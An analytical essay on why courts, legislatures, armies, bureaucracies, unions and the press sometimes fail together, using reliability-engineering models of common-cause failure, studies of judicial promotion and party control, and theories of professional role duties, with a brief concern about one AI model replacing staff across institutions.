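# What made human-staffed checks on power fail independently of one another

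## What it means for checks on power to fail independently

A check on power is a body or group that can stop, delay, expose or punish an abuse by rulers. Modern states have six main kinds: courts, legislatures, militaries, bureaucracies, unions and the press. Judges can void an order, free a prisoner or jail an official. Legislators can withhold money, repeal a decree and, in many countries, remove the head of government. Soldiers can refuse to move against a crowd or a parliament, and because most seizures of power need armed men at some point, their refusal often decides the outcome. Civil servants can stall, ask for an order in writing or leave it unsigned. Union members can shut down trains and power stations. Reporters can only publicize an abuse, but many of the other checks cannot act until someone does.

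Several of these came into play in South Korea after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree, and the Cabinet had to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence, while his appeal against a life sentence for rebellion was still pending. Yoon had called in 11 Cabinet members shortly before he broadcast the declaration, and several of those present later testified that he had simply informed them of the decision. The legislature and the courts acted even though the Cabinet members had not prevented the declaration and the soldiers and police had formed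 the blockade.

Courts, parliaments, armies and newspapers have all failed at one time or another, but historically they did not always fail on the same occasions. The reason they did not now matters in practice because of AI substitution, the use of AI systems to do work or make decisions previously left to officials, soldiers or journalists. If one company's model drafts judgments, processes permits and researches news stories, then whatever corrupts or misleads it in one of these jobs may do so in all of them.

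Martin Landau, a theorist of public administration, argued in 1969 that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints the passage. By his argument, having six bodies watch one government is not a waste, though it may look like one to anyone concerned with economy. But duplicates are of little use if they err together. Reliability engineers have worked out most exactly when that happens, and most of the mathematics below comes from them.

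### Independence and common causes

A check fails when it does not act against an abuse that it had the means to resist. A labour court with no jurisdiction over the army, for example, has not failed when the army mutinies. Two checks fail independently when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* states this condition for machine parts as P(A fails | B has failed) = P(A fails), so the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities. If the joint probability is higher than the product, the failures are positively dependent. The joint probability can also be lower. Rausand's example is a pair of machines that heat each other, so that when one is down for repair, the other runs cooler and is less likely to break. Similarly, a newspaper's closure may make a rival less likely to fail, because the rival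 gains readers and reporters.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how much checks, or the people in them, tend to fail on the same occasions. It is 0 if their failures are unconnected and 1 if they always fail together. A source of independence is any feature of people or institutions that lowers ρ.

Even slight dependence between checks can greatly raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose there are five checks, each of which fails against a given abuse with probability 0.2. If they fail independently, all five fail with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in three thousand attempts. Now suppose a tenth of each check's failures come from a common cause, meaning a single event or influence that makes several checks fail at once. Here it makes all five fail, and it occurs with probability 0.02. Each check still has a probability of about 0.18 of failing for separate reasons,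 so the chance that all five do so together is 0.18⁵, or roughly 0.0002. The total is about 0.02, or once in fifty attempts, which is some sixty times the figure for independent checks. Examining the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still fails a fifth of the time. Adding more checks with the same common cause would not help either, since even fifty would all fail together with probability 0.02.

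Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where β is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. The value of a tenth has some precedent. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide for nuclear plants, offers 0.1 as a presumably cautious first guess, and Rausand describes an industry checklist that yields between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. Even at 1 percent, the five checks would fail together about seven times as often as independent ones. These figures are for hardware, so 0.1 is only an illustration for courts and newspapers. The true share could well be larger, because rulers sometimes try to disable all their critics at once, while few people try to do that to a plant's sensors.

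The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component or none. A real one may silence the judges and half the newspapers but leave the unions alone. The model also omits cascades, in which one component fails and its load shifts onto the next. Once a ruler has shut the legislature, the judges face the next decree without it, and they may give way for that reason even if no common cause affected both bodies. Engineers usually distinguish cascades from common causes because the remedies differ, but both break independence as defined above.

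Rausand divides a common cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed at all, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. If every senior judge in a country yields to threats of dismissal, the threats are the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one minister can dismiss them all. Rausand equates looking for coupling factors with looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Human checks have stayed independent largely because they lacked some of these similarities. People came into the court and the newspaper by different routes, worked to different rules, and often lived in different towns. AI substitution would introduce the same software into bodies that had never shared any. The IAEA guide treats fully diverse components as generally safe from common causes, but it warns about diverse components with identical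 parts inside them, as a court and a newspaper would be if they relied on one AI model.

### Why separately built safeguards still fail together

Two checks that share no staff, paymaster or procedures may still not fail independently. Software engineers relied on a similar separation in the 1970s and 1980s, when they had teams write several versions of the same critical program without communicating, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that simultaneous failures were far too common for the versions to be failing independently. Even so, arrangements of three versions in which two had to be right were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

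The explanation had come from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some cases are hard for everybody. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of case x, defined as the probability that a safeguard picked at random from all those people might have built would fail on it. Two safeguards built separately have no influence on each other, so on that particular case they both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which case will come up. Averaging over all the cases gives

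P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the squared mean. The variance is the amount by which the probability of both failing exceeds that product, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under a second, equally likely condition. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The coins do not affect each other, but seeing one land tails is evidence that the second condition holds, which makes tails more likely for the other.

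An excess of 0.01 is small, but in other cases the variance accounts for nearly all of the joint failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which no version of a program ever fails on 99 percent of the demands, and the rest are hard in varying degrees. A version picked at random fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplying that by itself would put the probability that two versions both fail at 0.000034, but the correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. When one version fails, the other also fails nearly two times in three. Politics probably resembles this example more than it resembles the coins. Most government business tempts nobody to abuse power, but a few occasions, such as a war or a wave of bombings, test every institution in the country.

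The derivation also applies outside software, because it assumes only that cases differ in difficulty and that the safeguards come from one population. Engineers have since extended it to other kinds of equipment. For checks on power, it implies that separating people from one another is not enough to make their failures independent if they are the same kind of people. Two courts with different judges, in different cities and on separate payrolls, will still tend to allow the same abuses.

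Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found a way past this result by dropping the assumption of a single population. If safeguards of kind A and kind B come from different methods, each kind has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for safeguard A tend to be easy for safeguard B, the two fail together less often than independent safeguards would.

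In a hypothetical country, the ruler abuses power in two equally common ways, by buying compliance with bribes and by appealing to an emergency. Judges have secure salaries and are hard to bribe, but they defer to the government when it invokes national security, so the court fails with probability 0.1 against bribery and 0.5 against the emergency. The press fails with probability 0.5 against bribery, because owners short of money take bribes, and 0.1 against the emergency, because reporters cover a crisis intensively. Overall, the court and the press each fail 30 percent of the time.

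| Pair of checks | Both fail, bribery | Both fail, emergency | Both fail, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court and a press | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 5% |
| Two such courts | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 13% |
| Two independent bodies, each failing at 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9% |

Each pair's figure differs from 9 percent because the covariance is −0.04 for the court and the press, and the variance is +0.04 for the two courts.

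Littlewood and Miller looked for a negative correlation in two sets of experimental data. They found a positive correlation in one, from the Knight and Leveson programs, and a negative one in the other, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. It is more plausible in politics, since judges and editors surely differ more than two teams of programmers do, but the press figure of 0.1 in an emergency is generous, given how readily editors can rally to a government under attack. Mixing equally good kinds of check is still better than repeating one kind, even if their difficulties are positively correlated. Littlewood and Miller also proved that where any single safeguard can prevent disaster, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the safeguards as evenly as possible over the available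 methods. With five checks and three ways of recruiting people, for example, two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

Checks often also differ in how reliable they are. Suppose the press in the example were much weaker and failed at 0.9 against bribery and 0.5 against an emergency. It would still be weakest where the court is strongest, and the covariance would still be −0.04. But the court and this press would fail together 17 percent of the time, more often than two courts would. A check that differs from the rest is therefore worth having only if it also works reasonably well.

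### How many officials a thousand officials amount to

The same problem arises inside each of these bodies, which often have thousands of staff. A ministry with a thousand officials has far fewer than a thousand independent chances of an objection if the officials think alike.

There is a standard formula for how many fewer. When n people each make a judgment and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they judged independently. The group is therefore as informative as a smaller group of independent people, whose number is

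n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calls the result the effective sample size and credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. For a thousand officials with ρ = 0.1, it is 9.9. For a hundred it is 9.2, so the other nine hundred add less than one independent person. However large the group, the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached a similar conclusion about forecasts and expert estimates, and found the limits remarkably tight. Condorcet's theorem, that a large enough jury of better-than-chance voters is almost certain to be right, assumes that ρ is zero. For AI models, the correlation is high enough that the nine models in Kohli's paper counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*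 (2026) as 3.51.

The formula concerns averages, and it can mislead anyone who uses it to estimate the chance that every check will fail at once. For example, the five checks with the common cause have a pairwise correlation of only about 0.08, which the formula converts into 3.8 independent checks. That many independent checks would all fail together with probability 0.2 raised to the power 3.8, or about 0.002, but the true figure is 0.02. A rare common cause that disables every check hardly raises the pairwise correlations, yet it accounts for almost all of the cases in which every check fails. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for this sort of reason that a single correlation coefficient could capture the problem. A low ρ measured over ordinary years is therefore weak evidence that the checks would fail independently in a coup.

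### When one refusal is enough and when many must refuse

The discussion so far has assumed that one person's success is enough, which is roughly true of some checks. One clerk with a copy of the document can leak it, and one judge can issue an injunction. Reactor protection uses the same design, with two separate channels that monitor the plant and can each shut it down alone. Other checks need many people to act at once. A strike by six drivers out of a thousand stops very little, a parliament needs a majority to repeal a decree, and a lone soldier who refuses to advance is likely to face a court martial.

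Independence helps when one refusal is enough, but it can do harm when many people must refuse together. Suppose a stoppage needs 500 of 1,000 workers, and each is ready to strike with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, about 300 will strike, give or take 15, and the stoppage has practically no chance. If they all make the same choice, it has a 30 percent chance. If each worker's probability is 0.6 instead, independent workers are almost certain to reach 500, while workers who all make the same choice have only a 60 percent chance. Eckhardt and Lee found the same threshold in programs that decide by majority vote. Adding programs to the vote makes the result more reliable on inputs where fewer than half of programmers go wrong, and less reliable on inputs where more than half do.

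An effective union works against independence. Its ballots, strike fund and picket lines make each member's decision depend on the others', so a rail workforce in which only 30 percent are willing to strike can sometimes stop the trains. The same dependence also keeps members at work together. Each person either refuses or doesn't, so the correlation between refusals equals the correlation between failures to refuse. A ruler who wins over the union's leadership may therefore gain the whole membership's compliance.

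Using different kinds of checks can backfire in the same way. Littlewood and colleagues note that in systems needing two out of three components to work, a mixture of methods may do worse than one method throughout. Suppose there are three equally common abuses and three checks, each of which resists a different abuse. The ruler never succeeds if one refusal is enough to stop an abuse, but always succeeds if two are needed, because only one check resists each abuse. Three identical checks, all resisting the same abuse, would stop a third of the abuses under either rule.

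Most real checks begin with a step one person can take alone but depend on other people to finish. A judge can sign an arrest warrant alone, but others have to carry it out. Kim reports that Yoon used presidential security forces to resist arrest some weeks after he was impeached. One person can leak information, but an editor has to be willing to print it and someone with the power to act on it has to do so. A country therefore needs independence for the first step and a good deal of coordination for the steps that follow.

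Where one refusal would be enough, there is also a risk that everyone waits for someone else to refuse. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms Sagan proposed: common-mode error, in which one fault spoils several safeguards; social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the rest; and overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because the protection looks ample. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three. Checks on power could suffer from shirking if a judge left a doubtful decree to parliament while members of parliament left it to the judge. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that numbers need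 careful thought, not that extra guards bring no benefit. That seems right for checks on power too, since the mechanisms are a reason to expect less from a seventh check than from the second, but not a reason to do without it.

### When the ruler chooses where to attack

In all the models above, cases arrive at random. Eckhardt and Lee say so explicitly. The assumption is sensible for a flight computer, because the weather does not depend on the software's weaknesses. But a ruler studies the checks and picks the abuse they are weakest against.

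Against two courts, a ruler who is free to choose will always appeal to an emergency and will get past both 25 percent of the time, well above the 13 percent average. Against a court and the press, neither kind of abuse succeeds more than 5 percent of the time. To reach 25 percent there, the ruler has to bribe the newspaper owners and stage an emergency for the judges at the same time, whereas the emergency alone is enough against two courts. This assumes that each check responds only to the pressure that works on it.

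Five checks on power are independent against a deliberate attacker to the extent that the attacker must bribe, threaten or do favours for each one separately, and winning over four makes the fifth no easier. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, had to buy judges, legislators and television owners one at a time, and the television owners cost far more than the judges. Low correlation between past failures doesn't prove this kind of independence. Five bodies may have failed on different occasions for decades and still answer to one minister who appoints all their heads, in which case an attacker needs to win over only the minister. If all five used the same AI model, the attacker would need to win over only whoever controls the model's instructions.

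## Separate recruitment, terms of office and career rewards

A ruler who could appoint the heads of every institution would have little need to bribe or threaten them. Most constitutions prevent this by having different people choose the members of each body. In the United States, voters in 435 districts elect the House of Representatives every two years. Senators represent whole states and serve six years, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, and the president wins a separate national election every four years. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, and they can then serve for life. Most permanent civil servants are hired by examination or on their qualifications, and the officials who assess them usually stay in their posts longer than the minister. Military academies and university training programmes supply most army officers, and boards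 of senior officers recommend promotions. Union members elect their leaders, and editors hire reporters without government approval.

Institutions are less likely to fail together when different people select their members. A selector tends to pick people who share some quality, such as loyalty to the selector, and if one person picks everybody, that quality turns up in every institution. Separate schooling has a similar effect, because cadets and law students spend years learning different habits from different teachers, though the separation is often weaker than it looks. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, followed 2,588 US district judges from 1930 onward and found that graduates of five law schools accounted for a fifth of the judges' years of service. Where senior officials and editors come from the same few universities as the judges, they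 will probably share some of the judges' blind spots.

James Madison (1788) made the classic case for this design in *The Federalist 51*, during the debate over ratifying the US Constitution. He argued that each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others. Under a strict version of this principle, the people would choose legislators, executive and judges through "channels, having no communication whatever with one another". Madison made an exception for judges, partly because the work requires unusual qualifications and partly because permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He thought that if the legislature controlled the salaries of judges or the president, their independence in other matters would be only nominal. Because the legislature would inevitably be the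 strongest branch, he also wanted it split into two houses, elected in different ways and with as little connection between them as possible.

Staggered terms keep a ruler from filling an institution all at once. Suppose a court has nine judges who each serve eighteen years, with one seat opening every two years. A president who serves two four-year terms fills four seats, one short of a majority. If all nine terms ended together, whoever held office that year would choose the whole court. US Supreme Court justices serve for life and vacancies follow no schedule, so a president's influence over the court depends a good deal on luck. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in his four years as president, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four.

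A ruler can also create vacancies. Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 from the start of 2012, which opened many senior posts at once. The EU's Court of Justice found the change unlawful later that year, but by then new judges held many of the posts.

### When one party holds several branches

Madison relied on separate selection, but he also wanted officials to have personal motives for resisting the other branches. He expected ambition to supply them, since a legislator's own power would shrink if the legislature's did. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues, however, that the rivalry that matters is between parties. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, the article drew controversy months before it appeared because it attacked an orthodoxy that schoolchildren could recite.

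Their argument is based on the incentives of elected politicians. A member of Congress from the president's party shares voters and donors with the president, usually does better at the polls when the president is popular, and may lose a primary for obstructing the president. Such a member gains very little by defending the powers of Congress. Congress can therefore be expected to compete with the president when another party controls it and mostly cooperate when the same party holds both. The Constitution requires the branches to consist of different people, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but not of different parties. If voters in every district and state choose by party, Madison's separate channels can all put the same party in office, and that party becomes a common cause of failure.

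The record of congressional investigations fits fairly well with the idea that Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls it. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. The House has impeached three presidents, including Trump twice, and the other party controlled the House each time. But American government was divided for roughly seven years in ten between 1969 and 2019, so three scandals picked at random from that period would all fall in divided years about a third of the time. The impeachments are better evidence, though there are only four.

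Gregory Elinson, also a law professor, replies that parties are less united than this account assumes. His *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023) treats partisanship as a product of rules and procedures that help members join forces or go their own way, rather than as a fixed identity. In a 2020 post on the law blog Balkinization, he gives the example of the Republicans, who held the presidency and both houses but failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act because conservatives and moderates could not agree on a replacement. That failure is only loosely comparable to stopping an abuse of power. A closer case came in 1937, when a Senate with a huge Democratic majority voted 70 to 20 to send back to committee Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court.

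Elinson acknowledges that divisions within a party slow its resistance to a hostile president as well as its help to a friendly one. In 2019, disagreements among Democrats delayed the House's impeachment inquiry for months and narrowed the charges. A legislature can act only when a majority acts together, so party discipline makes it a stronger check when the majority opposes the ruler and a weaker one when the majority supports him.

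In December 2024, opposition members held 192 of the 300 seats in South Korea's National Assembly. That was enough to repeal President Yoon's martial-law decree without help, though 18 members of his own party voted with them. Impeachment needed 200 votes, so divided government was not enough without defectors from Yoon's party. The first attempt failed because nearly all of his party stayed away, much as Levinson and Pildes would predict. A second attempt a week later passed with 204 votes, at least twelve of them from his party.

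Parties can matter as much in countries with different constitutions. Stephen Gardbaum argues, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, that party and electoral systems can combine powers that a constitution separates, or divide powers that it combines. In a parliamentary system the government normally controls the legislature, but in a three-party coalition each partner may have a veto.

A party can extend its influence to the courts through appointments. When Elinson wrote his 2020 post, Senate Republicans were deciding whether to replace Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg before the election, and several had voiced discomfort. All but one Republican senator later voted to confirm Amy Coney Barrett. A party that cannot agree on health insurance may still agree on judges, who remain on the bench long after the party loses its majority.

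### Promotion as a reward

Even an official whom the ruler did not choose may want something from the ruler later. If the ruler decides who gets promoted, ambitious officials in many different offices have the same reason to favor the ruler, even if they never speak to one another. Permanent tenure, which Madison thought would free judges from whoever appointed them, does remove the fear of dismissal. But a district judge may still hope for a seat on a court of appeals, and the president makes the nomination.

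Such promotions are rare. Davidson and colleagues counted 232 among their 2,588 judges, or about 0.64 percent of judges a year. The odds were about eight times higher when the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had first appointed the judge. Under Republican presidents, the odds also rose by about a third for each standard deviation increase in how often a judge had ruled for the federal government in civil cases. Under Democratic presidents there was no significant association. The Republican correlation may reflect a reward for those rulings, but Republican presidents may simply have preferred conservative judges, who also sided with the government more often.

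In *Courting the President*, Black and Owens (2016) compared how appeals court judges who had been on a president's shortlist for the Supreme Court voted while a seat was vacant and at other times. Their summary, *Legal scholarship highlight*, gives the results as predicted probabilities. A shortlisted judge had a 27 percent chance of voting for the United States in ordinary times and a 54 percent chance during a vacancy. The chance of voting in line with the president's ideology rose from 42 to 51 percent, and the chance of writing a dissent, which lets a judge set out views without compromise, rose from 8 to 18 percent. Judges who had never been on a shortlist showed no such changes. Because the shortlisted judges' behavior changed with vacancies, a fixed difference in outlook between them and other judges cannot explain the results.

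A vacancy works like the hidden condition in Eckhardt and Lee's coin example. If seats were vacant half the time, a shortlisted judge would vote for the government in about 40 percent of cases overall. If five such judges voted independently, they would all vote for the government about 1.1 percent of the time. Because a vacancy affects all five at once, the actual figure would be 2.4 percent.

### How Trump's appointees voted on immigration

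Klerman (2025), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, looked for a similar effect in challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies. The cases came from a litigation tracker kept by Just Security, a law and policy journal at New York University, and ran from 20 January to 24 August 2025. They included challenges to the use of the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law from 1798, to the order restricting birthright citizenship, and to the withdrawal of temporary protection from certain groups of migrants. Klerman left out disputes over how settled law applied to a particular person, as well as decisions by immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department and lack life tenure.

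Klerman included district judges' decisions to grant or deny a temporary restraining order or an injunction, and treated a decision as a vote against the government if it blocked any part of the policy. He also included appeals from those decisions, with each judge's vote as a separate observation. How an appeals judge's vote to narrow an order was classified depended on the rest of the panel. It counted as a vote against the government if the panel was unanimous, but as a vote for the government if the judge's colleagues would have upheld the order in full. A law student did the coding under Klerman's supervision.

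The figures below are the shares of votes for the government.

| Court | Trump appointees | Other Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All courts | 62% | 51% | 20% |
| Supreme Court | 67% | 78% | 17% |
| Lower courts | 58% | 29% | 21% |

In the lower courts, Trump's appointees voted for the government twice as often as other Republican appointees, who were statistically indistinguishable from Democratic ones. On the Supreme Court, Trump's appointees were no more favourable to the government than the other Republican appointees, who include the two most conservative justices. The figures for all courts combined obscure much of the lower-court pattern, because each Supreme Court case supplies nine votes and a district court case only one.

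Almost all of the lower-court difference came from younger judges. Trump appointees aged 55 or under voted to uphold the policies 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those over 55. Klerman chose 55 as the cutoff because presidents prefer nominees who will serve for decades. Three quarters of promotions from district to appeals courts between 2016 and 2025 went to judges aged 55 or under, and none went to anyone over 58. Among Democratic appointees, whom Trump would not have promoted, the rates for the two age groups differed by only four percentage points.

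These percentages are based on very few votes. The lower-court comparison has 19 votes by Trump appointees and 21 by other Republican appointees, and Klerman reports a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The age comparison is between eight votes out of ten and three out of nine. Klerman gives p = 0.04 for it, which matches a test designed for large samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.07, and if one of the eight votes had gone the other way, even the large-sample test would give 0.11. Both tests also treat the votes as independent, although judges on one panel hear the same case and arguments. Klerman urges caution about samples this small.

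Klerman thinks the prospect of promotion is the most plausible explanation. The main alternative is that younger Trump appointees think differently from older ones, perhaps because they came up through a more combative conservative legal movement or because Trump's advisers looked for something different in them. Democratic appointees show no age gap, which counts against the idea that younger judges in general favour the government, but younger conservatives may still differ from older ones. The data on other Republican appointees can't be used to test this, because all of those judges were over 55.

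Studies of other subjects have found mixed results on age. Brown, Epstein and Gulati (2025), in *Guns, Judges, and Trump*, examined lower-court rulings on gun rights. As Klerman reports their results, Republican appointees aged 55 or under supported gun rights in 60 percent of votes after the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision of 2022, compared with 29 percent for older ones, and Democratic appointees again showed no difference by age. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2025) found no age gap among Trump appointees in appeals over religious freedom. Those judges did vote for Christian and Jewish plaintiffs more often than Democratic appointees (54 percent compared with 31 percent) and for Muslim plaintiffs less often (17 percent compared with 44 percent).

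Klerman suggests that the age gap is widest on immigration because Trump and his supporters care most about it and the press follows it closely. That could be right, but neither ambition nor a real difference in views easily explains the result on religion. If younger appointees were more conservative on every issue, the gap should have appeared there too. One possible reason it didn't is that Choi and colleagues studied only appeals judges, who have just nine higher seats to hope for, whereas district judges have many more. The judges' later votes should provide a better test. If ambition is the cause, the younger appointees should become less favourable to the government once they are too old for promotion, or once a president who would never promote them takes office. If their views differ from those of older appointees, their votes should stay much the same.

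Plaintiffs also have some choice of where to sue, and opponents of an administration tend to file where they expect sympathetic judges. Trump appointees may therefore have heard a different mix of cases than Democratic appointees. If lawyers took only their strongest claims to unfriendly courts, the figures understate how far the judges differ. If those courts mostly heard cases that had to be filed there, such as petitions from detainees held in Texas, the figures could be biased in either direction. Choice of court explains the age gap less easily, unless younger appointees sit in different places from older ones. Choice of court also affects how well the courts check the president, since a plaintiff who can choose among several needs only one judge who does not lean the president's way, at least until the appeal.

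Trump's appointees in the lower courts still voted against the government 42 percent of the time, which Klerman says could reflect either their independence or how radical the policies were. Judges' ideas of what the job requires may restrain some of their ambition.

### Conditions for keeping appointments and careers separate

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court combines several of these protections. Its sixteen judges serve twelve-year terms and cannot be reappointed. Each house of parliament elects half of them, and a candidate needs two thirds of the votes, so the governing parties usually have to reach an agreement with part of the opposition. By contrast, a president and a Senate of the same party may in practice act as one selector. The drawback of the two-thirds rule is that a minority can block an appointment indefinitely, and a government under pressure may be tempted to change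 the rule.

Slow turnover delays a new ruler's appointments, but this helps only if the ruler cannot add seats or lower the retirement age. It also preserves the choices of past rulers. If a ruler stays long enough to fill most of a court, that ruler's appointees will remain the majority for years after the ruler leaves.

The ruler must also have little to offer people once they are in office. One remedy is to stop promoting judges. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, note that some people think a norm against promotion would encourage independence and others that it would weaken the incentive to excel, but they don't take sides. A less drastic remedy is to let other judges decide on promotions. Davidson and colleagues found that judges in the United States whose rulings were overturned more often were less likely to be promoted, so higher courts there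 already have some influence of this kind. But when senior judges control promotions, junior judges have a reason to please them. This keeps the courts' failures separate from those of the army or the press, but makes judges more likely to fail together. Grand jurors, whom a court picks by lot, have no promotion to seek and leave when their service ends.

Rewards can also come after office. Elinson notes that members of Congress need work if they lose their seats, and that party loyalty can lead to a well-paid lobbying or media job. A judge at the end of a single twelve-year term may be in a similar position. If the ruler's friends control the best jobs outside government, they can offer them to a judge, a general and an editor alike, even if the three were chosen separately.

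## Different professional duties for judges, soldiers, civil servants and journalists

Even when one ruler chose a group of officials and can promote them, they may react differently to the same order because they have learned different ideas of what their jobs require. A judge who refuses to approve a detention usually does so because no law allows it. A reporter who hears about the detention wants to know whether the story is true and whether readers ought to know. Their professional duties differ, so an argument that convinces the judge she may approve the detention may have no bearing on whether the reporter should publish the story.

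Philosophers use the term "role morality" for the view that a job creates duties its holder would not otherwise have. Pogge (2006) explains that, on this view, people in certain roles may properly disregard some considerations that would otherwise weigh heavily, and give great weight to others they could otherwise ignore. A defence lawyer, for example, works for the acquittal of a client she believes to be guilty. *Lawyers and Justice* (Luban 1988) examines the conflict between role morality and the common morality that binds everyone, and concludes that lawyers may follow the rules of their role only if the role itself is morally justified.

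The main objection is that a role cannot excuse wrongdoing. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, argues that institutions ordinarily cannot make a wrong act permissible by assigning it to someone. Promising to do the act doesn't make it permissible either, since a contract killer also makes a promise. Renaming the act doesn't change what it is. A lawyer who deliberately plants a false belief has deceived someone, even if the profession calls it zealous advocacy. Applbaum's extreme case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, guillotined him in 1793, and then executed the losers of each later struggle with the same professional detachment.

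Defenders of roles usually answer by appealing to a division of moral labour, in which each person attends to a narrow set of concerns and the system as a whole takes account of them all. Applbaum distinguishes several versions of this claim. In the weakest, which he attributes to Madison, institutions only anticipate and neutralise the harm that one-sided people do. A theory of checks on power needs no more than this, but it works only if the one-sided people are on different sides. Sanson's duty was to serve whoever held power, so it did not restrain any ruler.

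Pauer-Studer (2018) argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that professionals can become complicit in an institution's wrongs because their roles depend on its principles. If a ruler rewrites those principles, an official who follows them conscientiously may do more harm than a lazy one.

### One order, four professions

The table gives the usual position in liberal democracies, though the details vary by country.

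| Profession | Owes loyalty to | Must refuse to | Answers to | Argument most likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | The law | Decide a case on instructions | Higher courts or a judicial council | This is a political question, so leave it to the government |
| Soldiers | The constitution, through the chain of command | Carry out a clearly unlawful order | Superior officers and courts martial | The order is lawful, and civilians have the right to give it |
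| Civil servants | The government of the day, within the law | Use powers or money without legal authority | Senior officials, often under a civil service commission | The minister has decided, and your job is to be neutral |
| Journalists | Readers and confidential sources | Publish a known falsehood or expose a source | Editors, and courts after publication | Publication would cost lives |

Suppose a president orders the army to hold forty critics in a barracks without charge. A prisoner's family petitions a judge for habeas corpus, which obliges the jailer to justify the detention in court. The judge asks which law permits it, and if there is none, she orders the prisoner's release. The president's best reply is to declare a state of siege and argue that judges should not decide what an emergency requires.

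The officer in charge of the barracks asks whether the order is lawful and whether it came through the chain of command. *Breaking Ranks* points out that American officers swear allegiance to the Constitution, not to any one person. A president's wish is therefore not enough. But soldiers also have a duty to obey, and this officer will probably comply if government lawyers produce a decree that seems to authorize the order.

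In the interior ministry, a civil servant has to find addresses, pay for food and keep a register of prisoners. He asks what legal power and which budget cover the work, and he may want the instruction in writing. If the minister signs, the civil servant may feel that responsibility has passed to the minister. Applbaum argues that officials still have to judge whether a policy is just and legitimate, and that this judgment will sometimes justify disobedience. He therefore rejects the argument, often heard from British civil servants, that their role properly excludes their personal moral objections. Nagel's *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1979) describes a related illusion. Public officials accept strict limits on private gain and in exchange enjoy remarkable freedom in how they use public power. An official who would never take a bribe may therefore feel blameless while he arranges the detentions.

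The reporter doesn't need to decide whether the detentions are legal, because mass detention is news even when it is lawful. She asks who saw the prisoners and whether a second source will confirm the account. The president may still persuade her editor that the prisoners belonged to a terrorist cell and that a story would warn its other members. The *New York Times*, for example, held back its report on warrantless wiretapping for about a year, until December 2005, after the White House argued that publication would damage national security.

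The four professions therefore have different reasons to resist, but those reasons are not all independent. The officer and the civil servant both rely on the law, and judges decide what the law is. Once a court has approved the detentions, the officer and the civil servant lose their best ground for refusing, and the court's failure spreads to them. Alexander Vindman, an Army officer on the National Security Council staff, testified to Congress under subpoena during the first Trump administration. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation* reports that, when asked what he would have done if the president had ordered him to ignore the subpoena, he said he would have let the courts settle it.

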